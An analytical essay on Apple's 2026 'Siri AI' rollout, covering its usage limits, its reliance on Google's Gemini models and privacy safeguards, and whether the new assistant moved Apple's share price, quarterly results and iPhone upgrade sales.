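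Apple says in its usage terms that a feature may stop working or do less once someone reaches a limit, but the device's other features will keep working. It also reserves the right to change or remove any Apple Intelligence feature at any time without notice. This clause is common in the terms of online services but would be strange if applied to the iPhone's camera or keyboard.

AI can be essential even if its use is limited. Many people could hardly manage without mobile data, yet they accept a monthly allowance because it usually lasts. Most owners will never notice Siri AI's limit if it affects only people who make hundreds of requests a day, but ordinary users will learn not to rely on Siri AI if the limit stops them in the middle of the afternoon. Apple's wording allows either. What Siri can still do after a user reaches the limit matters nearly as much as how high the limit is. An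 assistant that can still set a timer and find an email using an on-device model would be much less frustrating than one that stops responding.

### Whether an essential part can depend on Google

Another objection is that, if AI is essential to the iPhone, Apple has let Google, a competitor in smartphones, supply part of what makes Apple's phones worth buying. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* describes Apple's agreement with Google as a retreat from building its own AI software and infrastructure. The Next Web (2026) focuses on privacy and says Apple is handing AI processing to "its largest competitor's cloud". It says the rebuilt Siri runs on a Gemini-based model with 1.2 trillion parameters in Google's data centres. Apple says only the most demanding requests go there, but has not said what share of requests that is.

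Federighi replied on the day of the presentation. Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers." He also said that Apple used none of Google's app code and did not rely on Google Search for Siri's knowledge.

His statement doesn't establish how far Apple's models are based on Gemini. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said that the four models on Apple's chips were custom-built, trained on proprietary data and refined with the outputs of Gemini models. MacRumors took this to mean distillation, in which one model learns from the answers of a stronger one. According to 9to5Mac, Jason Cross of Macworld concluded that those four were custom versions of Gemini and that Cloud Pro was essentially Google's standard model, probably with different training data.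 Apple says that all its models began from "a common initial foundation" but does not say whether Google supplied it. Apple could have started from Gemini and still be right that it doesn't use the versions Google offers its customers.

Apple has a more complete answer on privacy. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple controls all the software that handles these requests on Google's machines, and that its devices will trust only software Apple has approved. Apple also keeps a permanent record of the hardware involved and promises to publish the software so that outside researchers can inspect it. These measures address the fear that Google could read users' messages. But Apple said in June that it would phase in the full protections over the summer, so the system did not have all of them when developers began testing it.

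Apple apparently thinks some customers will care where their data goes. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* reports that Apple asks users for permission before certain drawing features in its office apps and Freeform use Google Cloud.

Apple still depends commercially on an outside supplier, despite the privacy rules. TechRadar compares the arrangement to Apple's usual practice of finding the best supplier of a component and having it make a special version. The comparison is a fair defence of Cook's word "essential", because a phone's screen is essential whoever makes it. Apple also built the orchestrator and most of the software around the models by itself, and this software makes Siri AI more than a chatbot.

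Apple expects to update its models with Google's future work, whereas a phone does not need a new screen from the supplier every year. If the two companies stopped working together, Apple could presumably keep running the four models that use its own chips, if the unpublished agreement allows it. It would have to find somewhere else to run Cloud Pro, and perhaps another source of improvements for all five models.

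## Whether the new Siri changed sales and analysts' judgements

In May, optimists expected a convincing Siri to raise Apple's share price first and its iPhone sales later. The shares fell when Apple presented the new Siri, then recovered over the summer. Sales kept growing, but nearly all the growth Apple had reported by December came before Siri AI was available to the public.

### The fall in the shares after WWDC

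Apple's shares reached a record of about $317.40 during the presentation on 8 June but closed that day at $301.54, down 1.89%, according to MacRumors' *AAPL Stock Slides Following WWDC, But Analysts Broadly Raise Targets* (2026). By the close on 10 June, they had fallen to about $290.55. MacRumors put the week's loss at roughly $25 a share, measured from the brief high on 8 June, but the loss from the previous Friday's close was about $17, or 5.5%. The shares were still 7% above their price just before Cook spoke in April.

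MacRumors linked the fall partly to a mixed reaction to Siri AI, which Apple was withholding from iPhones in the EU and from China. Morgan Stanley estimated that these two markets made up about 35% of iPhone shipments over the previous twelve months. Apple announced both exclusions on the day of the presentation, so investors could have lowered their expectations even if they liked the software.

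The exclusions weaken the upgrade argument considerably. A one-percentage-point rise in the yearly upgrade rate would add sales of about 15 million iPhones worldwide, worth $14.6 billion. If the rise happened only where Siri AI is available, it would add under 10 million, worth about $9.5 billion, assuming iPhone owners are spread across countries roughly as shipments are. Apple could still gain the remaining sales later if it reached agreement with regulators.

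Several brokers raised their price targets that week. TD Cowen went from $335 to $350, Maxim Group from $310 to $350, and Morgan Stanley to $360. Maxim expected better AI to help services and hardware, and raised its forecasts for fiscal 2027. Bernstein stayed at $350 and JPMorgan at $325. Jefferies and UBS also left their targets unchanged, within about 3% of the share price after its fall.

Brokers and investors differed partly because they were looking at different periods. Brokers usually set price targets for a year ahead, whereas many people who buy before a big event sell as soon as it is over. TradingKey, a financial news site, attributed the fall to such selling. Some MacRumors readers also objected that the wider market was falling. One compared closing prices and found that Apple had dropped more than some other shares on 9 June but ended up close to the Nasdaq index. If that is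 right, Siri explains even less of the fall.

### Record iPhone sales before the release

Apple's June quarter ended on 27 June, before the first public test version of Siri AI, so its results mostly reflect iPhone sales without it. Apple (2026) reported that revenue rose 16% to $109.4 billion. Wall Street had expected about $108.9 billion, according to MacDailyNews (2026). iPhone revenue rose 22%, the same rate as in the March quarter.

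In Cook's last earnings call, transcribed in *One last time, this is Tim* (Snell, 2026), Apple also reported a June-quarter record for iPhone upgraders. Some of them may have bought a phone after watching WWDC, but the quarter ended less than three weeks later. Cook blamed Apple's shortages on its own forecasts, saying the iPhone and the Mac were both doing "remarkably better than we thought". Apple evidently did not need the new Siri to sell more phones than it could easily make.

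Michael Ng of Goldman Sachs then asked whether the new Siri would drive demand for iPhones over the holidays, a question nobody had asked in April. Cook said Apple was "off the charts excited" and that testers had given good feedback, but he gave no forecast. He was more open about costs, admitting that Apple did not yet have a complete plan for the computing Siri AI would need.

Apple's shares fell about 4% in evening trading. The company had forecast growth of 9% to 11% for the September quarter, while Ben Reitzes of Melius Research said analysts had expected 12%. Apple blamed exchange rates and worse shortages for the slowdown.

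### The first results under Ternus

On 2 November Apple (2026) reported September-quarter revenue of $114.5 billion, up 12% and above both analysts' average forecast and Apple's own forecast range. The table compares the quarter with the two before it. Tariff refunds raised the gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, in the last two of these three quarters.

| | March quarter | June quarter | September quarter |
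|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | 17% | 16% | 12% |
| iPhone revenue growth | 22% | 22% | 17% |
| Services revenue growth | 16% | 12% | 10% |
| Gross margin | 49.3% | 50.1% | 47.9% |
| Gross margin without tariff refunds | 49.3% | About 48% | About 47% |
| State of the new Siri | Not yet shown | Shown on 8 June, developers only | Public for the last 13 days |

iPhone revenue was $57.6 billion. Wheatley (2026), in *Apple's stock drops as new CEO John Ternus delivers his first earnings*, reported that iPhone sales missed expectations, but other accounts disagree. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Apple’s Record Quarter as the Ternus Era Unfolds*, gives the forecast as $56.5 billion, which Apple beat by about $1 billion. (He is not related to Apple's finance chief.)

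Apple's results disappointed in China, where revenue rose 21% to $17.5 billion but fell short of the roughly $18.75 billion analysts had expected. Michael Parekh cites CNBC as saying that investors wanted to hear Apple's plans for China now that regulators had approved its AI software.

Apple's shares closed at $338.32 before the results and had fallen about 4% by the next morning. MacDailyNews' *Despite posting record earnings, Apple stock swoons* (2026) attributed the fall mainly to Apple's forecasts for the December quarter. Apple expected a gross margin of 45% to 46%, below the roughly 47% analysts had hoped for, and services growth of 8% to 9%, below the 10.7% they had hoped for. Its forecast of 7% to 10% revenue growth was better than expected.

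Memory prices account for most of the pressure on margins, and Ternus called their rise "unprecedented". Snell (2026) reports in *He admit it!* that Apple's commitments to buy components and manufacturing grew by $33 billion in one quarter.

Siri AI adds a smaller cost. Kevan Parekh said that Apple would count the assistant's cloud computing as a cost of services. It would also treat Siri AI as a service included in the price of a device, and spread the revenue from that part of the price over the device's life. If Apple assigned $10 of a $1,000 iPhone to Siri AI, for example, it would report $990 at the time of sale and the other $10 gradually over the following years. The real amount is not public, but this treatment will slightly reduce the hardware revenue Apple reports at first, even if Siri AI persuades some people to buy a phone.

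### Why the September quarter is a weak test

The public had Siri AI for 13 of the quarter's 91 days, and some people spent part of that time on the waitlist. Even a 10% increase in iPhone sales on each of those days would have added only about 1.4% to the quarter's iPhone revenue, assuming sales were otherwise evenly spread. Exchange rates had a larger effect on Apple's growth.

Apple's sales are uneven in September because it releases new iPhones then. The iPhone 18 Pro was on sale for only eight days of the quarter, all of them after Siri AI came out. A buyer may have wanted the camera, the chip, the new Siri or simply the latest phone, and Apple's revenue would be the same in each case.

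Comparing September with the year before doesn't show whether the new Siri changed sales either. Apple launched only the Pro models that month and planned to release the regular iPhone 18 and a new iPhone Air in the first half of 2027. Its folding phone, the iPhone Duo, reached buyers almost a month after the quarter ended. Apple had also raised Mac and iPad prices in June, Fortune (2026) reported. Snell points out that outsiders cannot tell how much of the growth came from higher prices, because Apple does not disclose how many devices it sells.

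The regional figures in *Apple Q4 financials* (Evans, 2026) slightly weaken the upgrade argument. Revenue grew 21% in Greater China, where mainland customers had no Siri AI, and 10.2% in the Americas, where English speakers had it. These figures cover all products and mostly predate the release, so they do not show that Siri AI failed to help, only that Apple can grow quickly in a large market without Siri AI.

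Weekly iPhone sales by country would be much more useful. Britain and France would be good countries to compare, because British iPhone owners could get Siri AI and French ones could not. If the same new phones went on sale in both countries and sales grew by 12% in Britain and 8% in France, the extra four percentage points might be the effect of Siri AI, provided the two markets had previously moved together. The United States would be a poor choice because Apple began a leasing scheme there in July, called Apple Upgrade, which gives Americans another reason to replace their phones sooner.

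Japan might offer another chance to test whether the new Siri changed sales, since Siri AI began supporting Japanese on 26 October, several weeks after the iPhone 18 Pro went on sale. But the iPhone Duo reached its first buyers at about the same time, so either could cause a jump in total iPhone sales there. Sales of the iPhone 18 Pro alone would be more informative.

Data on which phones people were replacing would also help. If Siri AI drives upgrades, the increase should come mainly from owners of phones that cannot run it, such as the standard iPhone 15. Owners of the iPhone 15 Pro already get it free, and some may keep their phones longer because of it. Apple and the mobile networks presumably have much of this information from trade-ins, but Apple reports revenue only for broad regions.

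Surveys could supply some of the missing evidence if they asked recent buyers why they had bought a new phone, and only then showed them a list of reasons. The satisfaction surveys that Apple quotes are little use here because the scores are already too high for Siri AI to raise them much. On the July call, Kevan Parekh cited a 451 Research satisfaction figure of 99% for the iPhone 17 family in the United States.

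### The figure of 2.5 billion requests a day

Apple publishes one number about Siri's use, more than 2.5 billion requests a day. AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion daily Siri requests put Apple's AI overhaul in perspective* (2026) reports the figure and says Apple cited it again during its November earnings discussion.

Apple's figure of "more than" 2.5 billion daily Siri requests mostly measures use of the old Siri, so it is very weak evidence about Siri AI. Schwartz (2026), in *Apple Says Users Make 2.5 Billion Siri Requests Daily*, reports that Lilian Rincon, an Apple vice president, gave the same figure on 9 September, five days before the public release of Siri AI. MacTechNews' *Apple nennt Zahlen zur Siri-Nutzung* reports that daily requests have apparently risen significantly since 2024, but any rise up to 9 September came before the general public had the new assistant. Requests may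 have increased since then, as "more than" allows, though Apple would have had reason to announce a large increase.

Across more than 2.5 billion active devices, the figure is roughly one request per device per day. A request to set a timer presumably counts the same as one to find a recipe in an old email and make a shopping list. The total doesn't show how many people use Siri, how often it succeeds, or whether anyone bought a phone to get it.

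Wamsi Mohan of Bank of America forecasts that about 1.36 billion people will each make ten AI requests a day by 2030. If Siri handled all 13.6 billion daily requests, its traffic would be more than five times the present level, assuming Apple and Mohan count requests in the same way.

### Which forecasts from May have held up

JPMorgan's and Needham's judgements have gained the most support. In May they wrote about AI mainly as a cost, and rising memory prices are now squeezing Apple's margins. *Apple's Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026) quotes MacRumors figures showing that research spending grew by $11.22 billion in fiscal 2026, to $45.77 billion. Not all of this spending went to AI, but the increase alone is about three quarters of the $15 billion a year that Wedbush hoped Apple would eventually earn from AI and storage.

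There is no sign of that $15 billion yet. Services growth has slowed, although Apple blames exchange rates for most of the slowdown. Snell thought analysts would be happy to hear that Apple planned to use AI to sell iCloud+. But Apple had not yet introduced the daily limits that would give people a reason to pay, so it is too early to say that Wedbush was wrong.

Barclays' complaint that Apple had no clear plan for earning money from AI still stands. When analysts raised the subject in November, Ternus declined to discuss future subscriptions and offered hardware as an example, saying AI gives people "a compelling reason for upgrading or switching". Optimists make the same argument, and it goes further than anything Cook said in April, but Ternus gave no figures to support it. Barclays was less accurate about Apple's results and share price. Apple beat the average revenue forecast in each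 of the next two quarters, and before the November results its shares were a third above the bank's $253 target.

Mohan had argued that investors should pay 37 times Apple's expected 2027 earnings. By November they were paying about 36 times the next year's expected earnings, according to Martin Yang of Oppenheimer. But Jacob Bourne of Emarketer gave a different reason from Mohan's for the high price, linking it to worries about how much Apple's rivals were spending on AI. At a share price of $338.32, Yang's multiple also implies expected earnings of about $9.40 a share, below Mohan's forecast of $10.29.

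Bourne had changed his emphasis. In the spring he worried about Apple's "cautious AI posture". In November he said its "tepid approach" to spending had protected its cash, and that partners such as Google's parent, Alphabet, could improve its AI at less risk. These views are compatible, but the second is much more favourable to the strategy Ternus inherited.

Craig Moffett's warning about buying Apple shares on hopes for Siri was right for a few days in June. Someone who bought at $310.26 on 3 June would have lost about 6% by selling a week later, but gained more than 10% by holding until 14 October, when Apple closed at $342.96 and was worth more than $5 trillion.

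Evidence from October gives less support to forecasts of a wave of upgrades. Nikkei Asia reported that Apple had cut that month's component orders for the iPhone 18 Pro by at least 15% because demand was weaker than expected. Loop Capital then lowered its rating on Apple from "buy" to "hold". Apple had cut an estimated 13 million iPhone shipments from its plans for the second half of 2026, and Loop thought the company was unlikely to make them up. That is nearly as many phones as a one-percentage-point rise in the worldwide upgrade rate would add in a year. MacRumors' summary of the Nikkei report mentions higher memory costs and $100 price increases, so Siri AI may have helped sales, but not enough to offset these pressures.

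Oppenheimer's view that Apple's AI had not measurably changed how people upgrade therefore still looks sound. Gene Munster predicted that iPhone growth in fiscal 2027 would exceed the expected 6% if the new Siri succeeded. His prediction cannot be tested yet, because the fiscal year began only on 27 September. The December quarter will be the first full one with Siri AI, but even strong sales will be hard to interpret. AppleInsider's *Apple still can't meet iPhone Duo demand* (2026) reported that Apple could not make enough of the new folding phones to meet demand, so the quarter's revenue will partly depend on how many it can build.
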